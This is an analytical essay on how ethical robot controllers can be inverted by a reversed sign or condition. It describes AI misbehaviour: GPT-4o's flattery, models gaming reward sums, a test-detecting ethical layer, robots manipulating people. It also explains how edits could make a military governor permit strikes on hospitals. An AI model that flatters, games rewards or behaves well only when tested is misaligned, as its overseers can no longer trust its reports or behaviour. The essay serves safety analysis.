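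A model that chases such a score without restraint ends up writing gibberish that happens to rate well. The group therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model's English:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to a piece of text, ρ is the probability the original model assigns to it, and β is the weight of the penalty. When everything worked, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

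A bug introduced in a code rewrite reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to produce negative text that was still natural language. They do not give the faulty formula, but their description fits −r − β log(π/ρ), which would result if the bug reversed the sign of the whole of R and then reversed the sign of the penalty again.

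The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so that the model would avoid it. Because of those low ratings, reversing the sign of the reward made such text score highest, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest that letting any labeller stop the training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers halt the production line, would have prevented it. Presumably, then, labellers were seeing the output but had no way to intervene. Without the second flip, the penalty would have pushed the wrong way and the model would have written nonsense, which is useless but harmless.

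In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had deliberately reversed the toxicity penalty in a drug-discovery model. The model then generated thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic, including some known nerve agents. They did this only on a computer, to assess the potential for misuse, and made none of the molecules.

### Which errors a test would catch

A wrong sign does the most damage, but it is usually the easiest error to find. Reading a few samples would have exposed the 2019 bug in minutes. In the shell game, one run with a player heading for the correct button exposes the aggressive robot, although a tester who tried only rescues would miss it. Programmers can also test the sign without running a robot, by moving the human's predicted position away from the danger and checking that the desirability value goes up. This test would catch even the weight of −0.001.

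An error in the size of a weight is harder to find. Robots with the weights (1, 1) and (0.001, 1) behave identically in both of the usual tests, although the second robot's first weight is a thousand times too small. The error would show only in a different layout, such as one with the buttons 1.5 metres apart, where the first robot would still help a losing player but the second would not.

OpenAI had a less clear-cut case of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once and that their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other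 changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update passed its automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and did well in a small user trial. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so it was unlikely to show that those ratings had too much weight. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

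An error in the size of a weight can also go unnoticed for a long time. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software. One, present since September 2024, threw away most of the data in each training step. The other was a weighting error. The software averaged each small batch of text and then averaged the averages, so a word fragment in a batch of 100 counted nine times as much as one in a batch of 900. The model still learned, but less well. Fixing the weighting alone raised its average test score from 48.3 to 49.1, about as much as scores vary from one run to the next, and fixing both bugs raised it to 54.0. Limozin and colleagues confirmed the bugs by comparing the results with those of separately written software, which few teams do routinely. A programmer building an ethical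 controller could make the same weighting mistake when averaging harm across groups with different numbers of people.

Sometimes no choice of weights is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models by reinforcement, describes a reward that added up points for several kinds of good behaviour. The model learned to collect the points without getting the answers right. In one run the reward stood at 0.50 while accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. It argues that retuning the weights only moves the loophole, because a plain sum will always reward some mixture of good behaviour and wrong answers. The shell game has a similar, small loophole, and adding the missing reward for the correct button would be a more sensible fix than raising the player's weight to 150 times the robot's.

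How soon people notice a misplaced reward seems to depend on how odd the results look, which has little to do with how harmful they are. In 2026 OpenAI explained why its models had been mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the company compared training outputs with and without these words and traced the mentions to one reward signal that scored outputs containing them higher. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees testing it noticed the goblins immediately.

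## Why helping and harming need the same abilities

A minus sign in a robot's program is dangerous only if the rest of the program can work out what would hurt someone. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an ethical robot will always have that ability. They do not set their argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

- To protect a person, a robot must predict the consequences of its actions and know what she wants.
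- To harm her effectively, it must be able to do the same.
- A small part of the program decides whether the robot uses these abilities for her or against her, and someone can change that part alone.
- Whoever builds an ethical robot has therefore done most of the work of building an unethical one.

### What protection and harm require

A robot has to predict harm if its job is to step in and prevent harm that it isn't causing. Not all protection requires prediction, though, since even a blunt plastic knife protects people without predicting anything.

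Helping or harming someone also requires information about what that person wants, and the Bristol robots had very little. The robot at the hole used danger scores, and the shell-game assistant used a distance from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield predict that ethical robots will ultimately need a basic understanding of people's weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where eight researchers give their separate views, Fabio Fossa imagines a robot that feeds a gravely weakened patient without ever hurting her physically. With her judgment intact, she decides to stop eating and let herself die. If the robot keeps feeding her, it is still physically safe, but it is arguably wronging her. It can't avoid this without some grasp of what she wants.

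The premise that harming someone requires knowing her preferences is false if it covers every kind of harm. A car can run someone over without any information about her preferences. The premise is much more convincing for swindles, because a swindler has to know what the victim hopes for and whom she believes.

But the argument works without this premise, as long as the abilities a robot needs to protect someone would also let it harm that person. This is almost automatically true of a robot that scores outcomes, because it has to score the worst action along with the best.

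Even then, the harmful action has to be on the robot's list of possible actions. An ethical assistant has no use for pointing to the wrong button, yet Vanderelst and Winfield included it among the five. If that action is removed from the scores worked out earlier, the remaining four score almost the same when the player is heading for the correct button, so the layer does not intervene. When the player is heading for the wrong button, doing nothing ties for the highest score. With ties broken as they were in the experiment, the aggressive robot would have done nothing in every game.

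The robot may also have learned more about helping than about harming. A care robot that has learned which reminders get a patient to take her pills may not have learned which false reminder would do the most damage, because its task never required it to.

### How small the deciding part is

Vanderelst and Winfield claim only that the difference between helping and harming is subtle "in our implementation". The two tasks by their nature require overlapping abilities, but a single line of code separates them here because Vanderelst and Winfield chose to keep the robot's values in a separate layer.

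The argument depends only partly on scoring outcomes. A robot with a duty not to deceive its user would also need to predict what she will believe, and a deceiver could use the same prediction. But changing one sign reverses a robot's conduct only if its program scores how well things go for the user and chooses the action with the highest score.

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded in the 2016 version of their paper that building ethical robots "necessarily facilitates" the construction of unethical ones, but changed this to "inevitably enables" in the 2018 version. "Facilitates" is the better verb, because a working ethical robot of this design clearly makes a harmful one easier to build. Read strictly, "enables" implies that nobody could build the harmful robot without the ethical one, but a programmer could have written the aggressive version from scratch with about the same effort. Neither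 adverb is justified, since both extend the claim to designs that nobody had tested.

The 2016 abstract still advocated ethical robots, provided that law and governance kept them from misuse. The 2018 abstract also dropped that endorsement and expressed serious doubts about using them where safety is critical. The later text changed from warning about "unscrupulous manufacturers" to warning about "unscrupulous actors", which includes hackers. Both versions had the same experiments and formulas, so the more pessimistic conclusion came from thinking further about the risks, not from new results.

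Still, the harder an ethical robot was to build, the more work it saves someone who wants a harmful one. The saving was small in the shell game because the whole prediction module was only a few lines of geometry. It would be large for a robot that understood its user's emotions.

### Neely's dropped object

Almost anything can be used to do harm. Erica Neely, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, points out that she could drop a heavy object out of a window onto someone's head, and that nobody concludes from this that all objects should be light. She was arguing that preventing misuse is a bad reason to build moral machines, and was not discussing the shell game, but her comparison also works against Vanderelst and Winfield. If their argument shows only that a capable tool can be misused, it applies equally to ordinary tools such as hammers.

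An attacker who drops a weight has to choose the victim and wait until she is underneath. Adding the minus sign requires less of the attacker, because the robot itself computes where the player is heading and how she responds to gestures.

Neely describes a tool that has no information about its user, the extendable grabber that people use to reach high shelves. It picks up a sock or a syringe of heroin without evaluating either. The ethical robot that Vanderelst and Winfield foresee would contain a model of its user's wishes and weaknesses. If that model records that the user of a care robot gets confused in the evenings and never questions her doctor's instructions, the robot already has information that a swindler might take weeks to learn.

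This reply is good for future robots but weak for the robot in the experiment, whose model of the player's psychology was a single assumption about pointing. It also applies to robots that aren't ethical. A sales robot built to predict what its customers can be talked into would have a similar model but no ethics. Both robots differ from Neely's heavy object because they have a model of the user. In his contribution to the joint paper, Winfield makes the separate point that ethical rules written in a few lines of code are unusually exposed to attack.

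### The hospital list in Syria

Information gathered to protect people can also be used to harm them when no robot is involved, because an air force needs the same coordinates to avoid a hospital as to bomb it. In 2014 the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, set up a "deconfliction" system in Syria. Aid organisations voluntarily submitted the coordinates of hospitals and other civilian sites, and OCHA passed these to the international coalition, Turkey and Russia so that their forces could avoid the sites. According to the UN summary reproduced in Hamza's teaching case *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, OCHA did not send the coordinates to the Syrian government but expected Russia to do so.

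Attacks nevertheless damaged several sites on the list. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a board of inquiry to investigate seven incidents in northwest Syria, and in April 2020 he released a summary of its report. The Moscow Times' *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia for Syria Hospital Attacks* (2020) reports that the board considered it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies were responsible in four cases, involving a school, a health centre, a surgical hospital and a child protection centre. UN News (2020) gives the other results. The board found it "plausible" that the government and its allies had damaged a second health centre. It thought that armed opposition groups or the extremist organisation Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had probably carried out a strike that killed 11 people at a Palestinian refugee camp. It did not examine the seventh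 incident, at a hospital that was neither on the list nor supported by the UN.

OCHA had emailed Russia accurate coordinates for the two health centres and the child protection centre about four to fourteen months before the attacks. In the text that Hamza reproduces, the board does not find that anyone chose targets from the list, and it says that it remained unclear whether the Syrian government had ever received the coordinates. The attackers may have used the list, ignored it or never seen it. The board could not visit the sites because the Syrian government did not answer its requests, and it repeatedly noted that its evidence was insufficient for a conclusive finding. It made no legal findings and did not name Russia.

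The case therefore shows that protective information could help an attacker, but not that it did. The board advised OCHA to notify all parties directly, including the Syrian government, unless an aid organisation asked it not to for security reasons. The danger is hard to remove because a list of hospitals can protect them only if the people who might attack them receive it.

### Whether people would follow the robot

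The aggressive robot harms the player by giving bad advice, which the player in the arena was programmed to follow. If a human player ignored the robot's gestures, an ethical robot that knew this could still keep her off the wrong button by standing on it. An aggressive robot that knew this could at most block her way to the correct button, because none of its five actions would get her onto the wrong one unless she trusted it.

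In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot during what seemed to be a fire. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them it performed badly on the way. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes it going into the wrong room and driving round in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door they had come in through, and all 26 followed it.

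In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come. These studies came closest to testing the aggressive robot, since the exit in the main trial was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several less alarming explanations that the researchers considered: participants may have sensed that they were in no danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. Participants doubted the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, however, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

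Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, tried to make a robot manipulate people as a con artist would. The robot was iCub, a humanoid with a childlike face, and 61 people took part. It began with small talk that included questions modelled on password-reset questions, such as a pet's name, and 92% of the participants answered all of them. The full numbers are in Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*.

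They then had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs for a prize of €7.50, and could touch the robot's chest for a hint. For each egg, 93% to 100% searched where the robot pointed. The 37 who found all five were unexpectedly offered the chance to look for a sixth egg, which would double their prize if they found it and lose them the whole prize if they didn't. The robot encouraged them to try. All 37 accepted, and 21 of them lost, though everyone received €15 in the end. Asked afterwards, 62% said that the robot had influenced their decision.

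The gambling result is less impressive than it sounds because the stake was small, many people were enjoying the game, and no comparison group received the offer without the robot's encouragement. The robot's hints had also always been correct, so participants had good reason to trust it. Still, inversion could take people by surprise. One comment reported in the thesis was that the robot "behaves ethically, because someone ethical programmed it", and someone who reasons this way would have no warning that another person had since changed the program.

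The thesis also describes an android made to look like a well-known professor, which asked 16 people in Japan to do increasingly improper things, such as deleting recordings and shredding confidential papers. Most hesitated and recognised that the requests were wrong, but did as the robot asked.

*Expectations Vs. Reality* (Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues, 2021) repeated the treasure hunt with an iCub that garbled its speech, jerked its arm and finally appeared to crash and restart. Among the 63 people analysed, the faults did not significantly reduce trust, and all 15 who found the five eggs gambled again. But participants went back to the robot for help less readily than in the original experiment. Only 22 of the 63 noticed all four faults, and none of the faults made the advice wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to a robot that misleads them.

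Two newer studies come closer to addressing that question. In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched a video in which a household health robot tells its user to take her medicine at 4 p.m., although she remembers the time as 5 p.m. When asked what they would do in her place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one. Most of those who followed the robot may have been cautious about human memory. But 35 people thought the most likely explanation was that someone else had changed the robot's information, and 12 of them said they would still take the medicine at 4 p.m. The patient was fictional, but the scenario closely resembles the case of an edited ethical robot, with a helpful machine, a hidden change and a user who has to decide whether to believe the machine or her own memory.

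In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search for marked cubes with a robot dog controlled by a hidden operator. The dog was either good or bad at finding the cubes, and it either followed the student around and celebrated each success or kept its distance. Each student then solved nine visual puzzles. Before the student answered each one, the dog stood next to the answer it recommended, which was wrong five times. The researchers had warned the students that the dog was still learning.

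Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. Students whose dog had been both incompetent and aloof copied it less. The difference between the two incompetent dogs was only just statistically significant for the copied answers, but much clearer in the students' ratings of trust. An ethical robot has to pay attention to people to protect them. Adding a minus sign to its evaluation rule would leave that attention in place, so people might still trust it to some extent.

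None of these experiments repeatedly showed people that the robot's advice had left them worse off. The students never learned which of their puzzle answers were wrong, and each evacuation happened only once. In a shell game, the player finds out at the end of every round. The aggressive robot misdirects her each time she is about to win, so she would probably stop listening after a few losses. A robot that gave good advice for months and bad advice once, when the stakes were highest, could do far more damage. Adding the minus sign to the Bristol robot would not make it behave this way, because it predicted only as far as the end of the current game and assumed that the player would trust it. The minus sign might be enough in a robot that could also predict how its advice would affect her trust later.

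## Which controller designs can be inverted

The shell-game assistant carries out the action with the highest score, so negating the scores makes it choose the worst action on its list. Other ethical controllers are built differently, and reversing a sign or condition has a different effect in each.

| Design | Effect of a reversed sign or condition | Does the robot start to seek harm? |
|---|---|---|
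| Picks the highest-scoring outcome | Picks the lowest-scoring outcome | Yes, if its list includes a harmful action |
| Filter that only blocks actions | Passes what it should block and blocks what it should pass | Usually only if the controller beneath it already proposes harm |
| Ranked rules | Depends on which rule, ranking or comparison changes | Sometimes, though many edits only make it neglect people |
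| Learned policy | The policy has no single line to reverse | Not this way, though the code around the policy may have such a line |

### Scores with several parts

Even in a controller that adds up scores, some signs are more dangerous to flip than others. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) lists four parts of the score that steered the e-puck in the hole experiment: how close a move took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a stand-in for a human, and how close it took the robot to the stand-ins.

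Reversing only the term for danger to the humans would make the robot look for moves that put someone in the hole. Reversing only the term for closeness to them would make it keep its distance, so it would neglect people but not pursue them. Reversing the whole sum would also make the robot avoid its own goal and prefer falling into the hole, so it might well do that before it hurt anyone.

### Filters

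Winfield's original safety design was a filter that only blocked dangerous actions. If someone reversed its condition, it would block the safe actions instead. A robot that had to choose from the remaining actions would then do something dangerous, even though nothing in its program scored harm as good.

Reversing the filter is less dangerous if the robot is always allowed to stand still. The robot then does harm only when its controller proposes a harmful action and the reversed filter lets it through. A delivery robot's controller might propose one when the shortest route runs through a person, whereas an armed drone's controller proposes attacks in normal operation.

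### Arkin's ethical governor

Dennis and Fisher note that the field generally credits Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. The group's ethical governor sits between a military robot's controller and its weapons and checks each attack the controller proposes. The group named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits, and tested it on a simulated drone.

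The governor stores each rule as a record. One of the group's examples protects cultural sites:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, such as religious buildings |
| Active | Yes |
| Logical form | The robot has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

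Another field groups the constraints into classes, which determine the order in which the governor applies them. The governor tests the logical form of each constraint, and the descriptions are for human readers.

The active field turns rules on and off. Planners use it to choose which rules of engagement apply to a mission, and an operator can use it to set a rule aside, so switching a rule off is one of the system's normal functions. The rules for a particular mission are stored in short-term memory, while the laws of war are stored in long-term memory, which nobody can change without special permission that requires two keys.

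Before the drone releases a weapon, the governor goes through five steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It loads the active constraints and ignores the inactive ones.
3. It checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack if none of them requires it.
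5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least carnage. It rejects every position that would break a prohibition, and blocks the attack if the expected damage is too high for the target's importance.

The fourth step makes the drone hold its fire by default, so deleting every constraint would make the governor block every attack. Deleting only the prohibitions would be far more dangerous.

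### One rule switched off, then reversed

In one of the group's test scenarios, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where it is allowed to attack. The controller proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies. The governor blocks the attack because the cultural prohibition applies.

Suppose someone switches off the prohibition. The governor no longer loads it, finds that the mission's rules oblige the drone to attack, and searches for a weapon and a release position. The target's importance is 2 on a scale of 5, which allows only low collateral damage, so the governor may still block the attack. If it finds a suitable position, the drone attacks the funeral. The edit removes a restraint but doesn't make the drone seek out cemeteries, so it would still attack the same fighters in an open field.

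Suppose instead that the prohibition stays on but someone reverses its condition, so that it applies when the target is *not* near a cultural landmark. The governor now blocks attacks in open fields and allows them in cemeteries. This drone attacks less often than the one with the rule switched off, but every attack is next to a landmark, so an observer would probably think somebody was targeting such places. The controller still proposes attacks only on fighters it has identified, though, and doesn't seek out mourners or monuments.

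The result is worse when the reversed rule affects the search for a release position, because there the governor chooses a position as well as filtering. In a second scenario, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejects every position from which a bomb would damage the hospital. It chooses one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

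If someone reversed the hospital rule, the governor would reject every position that spared the hospital and keep only those that hit it. The damage limit would probably stop the attack on a target of low importance. For a target of the highest importance, however, the group's table permits even high collateral damage, so the drone could bomb the hospital. This is active targeting of a protected place, and it takes only one reversed condition. (It still wouldn't make the drone fly off to find hospitals, because the search starts only after the controller has proposed a target.)

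Reversing some signs only breaks the program. In the group's outline, the search keeps a position if its carnage is lower than the lowest found so far, a figure that starts at infinity. If the test were reversed to require higher carnage, no position could pass it. To make the governor seek the most carnage, someone would also have to change the starting value.

Changing one word in the type field could have a larger effect by turning the cultural rule into an obligation. The rule would then require attacks near landmarks instead of forbidding them. The governor would approve an attack on fighters in a cemetery even if no other rule required it.

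### The operator's override

The governor also has a built-in way to reverse its answer. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan's *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* describes an override that works as an exclusive OR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Governor's answer | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
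| May fire | Off | Can fire |
| May fire | On | Cannot fire |

When it is on, the override always reverses the governor's answer, much as the minus sign reverses the shell-game robot's scores. Suppose an operator used it to stop an attack on a convoy in the open and left it on. If the convoy then drew up beside a hospital, the governor's own answer would change to "do not fire", and the override would free the drone to fire. Arkin and colleagues also describe the emergency stop as setting the permission to false, which would avoid this problem.

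The override designed by Arkin and colleagues lets an operator stop an attack at once from the console, but using it to allow a forbidden attack should take coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system first shows the operator each rule the attack would break, with an explanation, and the operator has to check them off one by one. It then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise not to let operators permit forbidden attacks at all, so that an override could only stop the drone from firing.

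The screens are part of a "responsibility advisor", which also makes the operator accept responsibility before a mission. The operator logs in, chooses a mission and confirms each obligation to use force. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator types their name to authorise the mission.

An official change to a rule should therefore come to the operator's attention, but the operator might not notice if someone reversed the rule's logical form. The operator reads a plain-text description, while the governor evaluates a formula. Someone could change the formula without changing the text, and the operator would still see on the screen that attacks on cultural property are forbidden.

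Researchers are still working on governors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. It describes the main unsolved technical problem as translating those limits into signals a weapon can act on, and it also calls for safeguards against tampering that removes the limits.

### Ranked rules

A controller can also compare actions by rules in a fixed order of priority. When Dennis and colleagues rewrote the e-puck's consequence engine, they replaced the weighted sum with such rules. Their version has a list that ranks humans above the robot and a table of how bad each outcome is. It selects the actions that are least bad for the humans, and from those, the ones least bad for the robot.

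The 2014 example is enough to work out what various edits would do. In it, a human is about to fall into a hole and the robot has four possible moves.

| Edit | Robot's move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ahead right | Robot collides with human, who is saved |
| Robot listed before humans | Ahead left or stand still | Human falls |
| Severity of a fall and a collision swapped | Ahead left or stand still | Human falls |
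| "Least bad" changed to "worst" | Straight ahead | Both fall |

The first two edits make the robot neglect the human. The last edit inverts how the robot treats the human, but also how it treats itself, because the same few lines of code handle both. A saboteur who wanted the robot to survive would have to reverse the comparison for humans only.

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes a later version for the NAO robots that follows Asimov's laws in order. It compares tasks first by how far each would leave the human from danger, then by how close the robot would get to the place it was ordered to go, and then by how far the robot would be from danger. Normally there are only two tasks, walking to one of two objects in the arena. If the human is heading for danger in both cases, a planner adds three places where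 the robot could intercept her.

If someone reversed the comparison for the human's safety, this robot would pick a task that let her walk into danger. But while she was heading somewhere safe, the planner would add no tasks, and neither of the robot's two existing tasks would steer her towards the danger. The short list of tasks limits the harm to neglect. The list would give less protection if it included a gesture like pointing to the wrong button.

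The thresholds matter as much as the ranking. The program treats all tasks that leave the human more than 1.5 metres from danger as equally good, so that small changes in the sensor data don't affect the robot's choice. If someone set this threshold to zero, every task would count as safe and the first law would never affect the choice of task. Bremner and colleagues point out that the robot's ethics depend partly on its thresholds.

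Their paper also contains a reversed comparison. The version in the university's repository defines the symbol for "is the better task" so that the better task leaves the human *closer* to danger. A robot programmed from that definition would be inverted. The NAO protected the stand-in in the experiments, so the error must be in the notation and not in the code, but it shows how easily specialists can overlook such a mistake.

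*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) uses a newer set of ranked rules, written in C. A table gives each rule a priority, such as 100 for protecting life and 50 for truthfulness, and a short function compares two actions rule by rule, starting with the highest priority. In the paper's example, an attacker asks where someone is. Only the truthful answer endangers a life, so the program ranks the lie higher.

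The program would tell the attacker the truth if someone either swapped its two priorities or reversed its comparison, though for different reasons. Adding a third option, refusing to answer, would show which change had been made. Refusing breaks neither rule, so the program with swapped priorities would refuse, while the program with the reversed comparison would still give the person away.

Drechsler and Plump also mark some rules as hard, and separate code rejects any action that breaks a hard rule if an alternative breaks none. This code would still work if someone reversed the comparison of priorities. In their table, only the rule against discrimination is hard, not the one protecting life.

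### Learned policies

A policy maps a robot's situation to its next action. A learned policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers. No single number is the evaluation rule, so reversing the sign of one would have no predictable ethical effect.

Some networks estimate how good each action would be, and ordinary code then picks the action with the highest estimate. Such a robot is a scoring controller, and changing the code to pick the lowest estimate could invert it. The result would depend on how well the network had learned to tell bad actions from terrible ones, which its training may hardly have required. A network that outputs an action directly has no ranking to reverse. Reversing the sign of the reward during training, as OpenAI did by accident in 2019, could also invert a controller, but this requires retraining the network.

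Some systems learn their ethics and then store them in a readable form. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, the Andersons' program, which learns from professional ethicists how to weigh duties against each other and stores the result as a set of inequalities. For example, a small gain in patient safety might outweigh a large loss of privacy. Someone could reverse a single inequality, and the robot would then make the wrong choice only in the cases that inequality covers, so the change would be hard to notice.

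Some newer designs combine learning with explicit rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a learning agent with a separate module of moral reasons, and *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines continuous risk estimates with symbolic rule checks for robot arms. The explicit part makes these systems easier to inspect, but an attacker could also edit it.

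### What the proofs cover

Several groups have used model checking to prove that an ethical controller follows its rules. The value of such a proof depends on which code it covers.

Dennis and colleagues could not check the e-puck's own program, because their tool worked on Java and the robot ran Python, so they wrote a simplified version in which a robot and two humans move on a five-by-five grid. They proved that a human never fell into the hole if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to her. They could not prove that no human ever fell, since the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. In this version one human never fell and the other fell 72% of the time. These results differ greatly from those with real robots, mainly because the grid was so crude.

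They then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. In all 65,536 cases, the engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action did so too. If someone changed "least bad" to "worst" in this version and ran the check again, the check would fail. But if someone edited the Python program on the robot, the proof about the Java version would still hold but would not apply to the edited program.

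Bremner and colleagues reduced this gap by having software translate the robot's Python rules into the model automatically. They proved three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws. With two tasks to choose from, each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the first attempt was still running after a week, so they added assumptions, such as that if task 1 is safer than task 2 and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 1 is safer than task 3. The three proofs then took 64, 73 and 76 hours on a desktop computer, but the robot in the experiments sometimes had five tasks to compare.

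A proof doesn't cover an edited program until someone runs it again, and the effort involved may tempt people to skip this. Rerunning it would reveal that someone had put obedience above human safety, but not that someone had reversed the function that decides which task leaves the human safer. The model checker treats this function as a black box and tries every answer it could give, so it proves only that the robot uses the answers in the right order. A controller with a reversed function would pass all three proofs, although an ordinary test with two known distances would expose the reversal immediately.

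The proofs also take the robot's values as given. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a simulated smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark. Its developers had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. The home followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. People needed the lights to get out, but switching them on counted as a bad effect, so the principle forbade it. The values looked sensible and the program applied the principle correctly, so someone had to check the specific case of a fire at night to catch the mistake.

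Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, separate these two kinds of checking. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot uses the severity of her illness and her mental state to estimate the risk to her. It accepts her decision if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium, and tries again at once if the risk is high. They checked the rules' structure for gaps, contradictions, loops and duplicates, and found none. A comparison with a model agreed with medical experts then showed that the robot was ignoring the long-term consequences of a missed dose. After they added this factor, one of two numerical tests still failed.

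Inverted rules could pass the structural analysis too. If someone swapped the responses to low and high risk, the robot would pester patients who hardly needed their medicine and give up on those in serious danger. The rules would still have no gaps, contradictions, loops or duplicates, so only the comparison with the experts' model would reveal the swap.

*Specifying Agent Ethics* acknowledges that formal proof may not yet be possible for purely learned controllers, which leaves testing. A learned policy is harder to invert with a small edit, but without a proof it is also harder to show that nobody has changed it for the worse.

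Some robots may also need to change their values while they run. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that updates its rules or values when the situation changes, and uses model checking to verify that every version respects certain key values. The verification covers the changes that the designers planned. If someone later adds a different set of values, the model checking has to be run again with that set included.

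## Who can change a robot's ethics settings

Every edit described so far requires someone with access to the code. Vanderelst and Winfield consider three such people in the 2018 version of their paper: a manufacturer who builds in behaviour that works against the user, an owner or support engineer who chooses bad settings by mistake or on purpose, and a hacker. They say hacking is undoubtedly the most serious risk, but give no figures to support this. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, expects accidents to be the most frequent problem, because robots will have more inexperienced or careless users than attackers.

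### The manufacturer

Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a company that, to exploit vulnerable users or gain a market advantage, gives its robots unethical behaviours much subtler than those in the shell game. Their example is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road.

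The Volkswagen emissions case is useful mainly as a warning about testing. With a little more code, an ethical layer could detect a standard test and apply the ethical rule only then, so the single run that would otherwise expose the aggressive robot would show a helpful one. The case is not a close match for a robot that cheats its owner, because Volkswagen deceived regulators and harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust.

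A company would have little use for the aggressive robot, since the company gains nothing when the player loses. A robot that gave some weight to its maker's profits would earn the company more and attract less suspicion. The shell-game robot with equal weights for both parties behaves somewhat like this, and a user who remembered its rescues might never suspect that it also hindered winning players.

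No ethical robots are on sale, so it is unsurprising that nobody has caught a company selling one with corrupted ethics. But researchers have found robots that did things their owners did not know about. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree Robotics pre-installed an apparent backdoor on its Go1 robot dogs, through which anyone could spy on customers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that Unitree's G1 humanoid sends audio, visual and spatial data to outside servers without the user's consent. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that it does so every 300 seconds. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

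An outsider can rarely tell whether a manufacturer meant to leave such a weakness. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Andreas Makris, who discovered the Go1 backdoor, asks whether Unitree introduces weaknesses on purpose or through sloppy development, and considers both answers equally bad. A minus sign in an evaluation rule would raise the same doubt, because it looks the same whether a programmer typed it by accident or on purpose.

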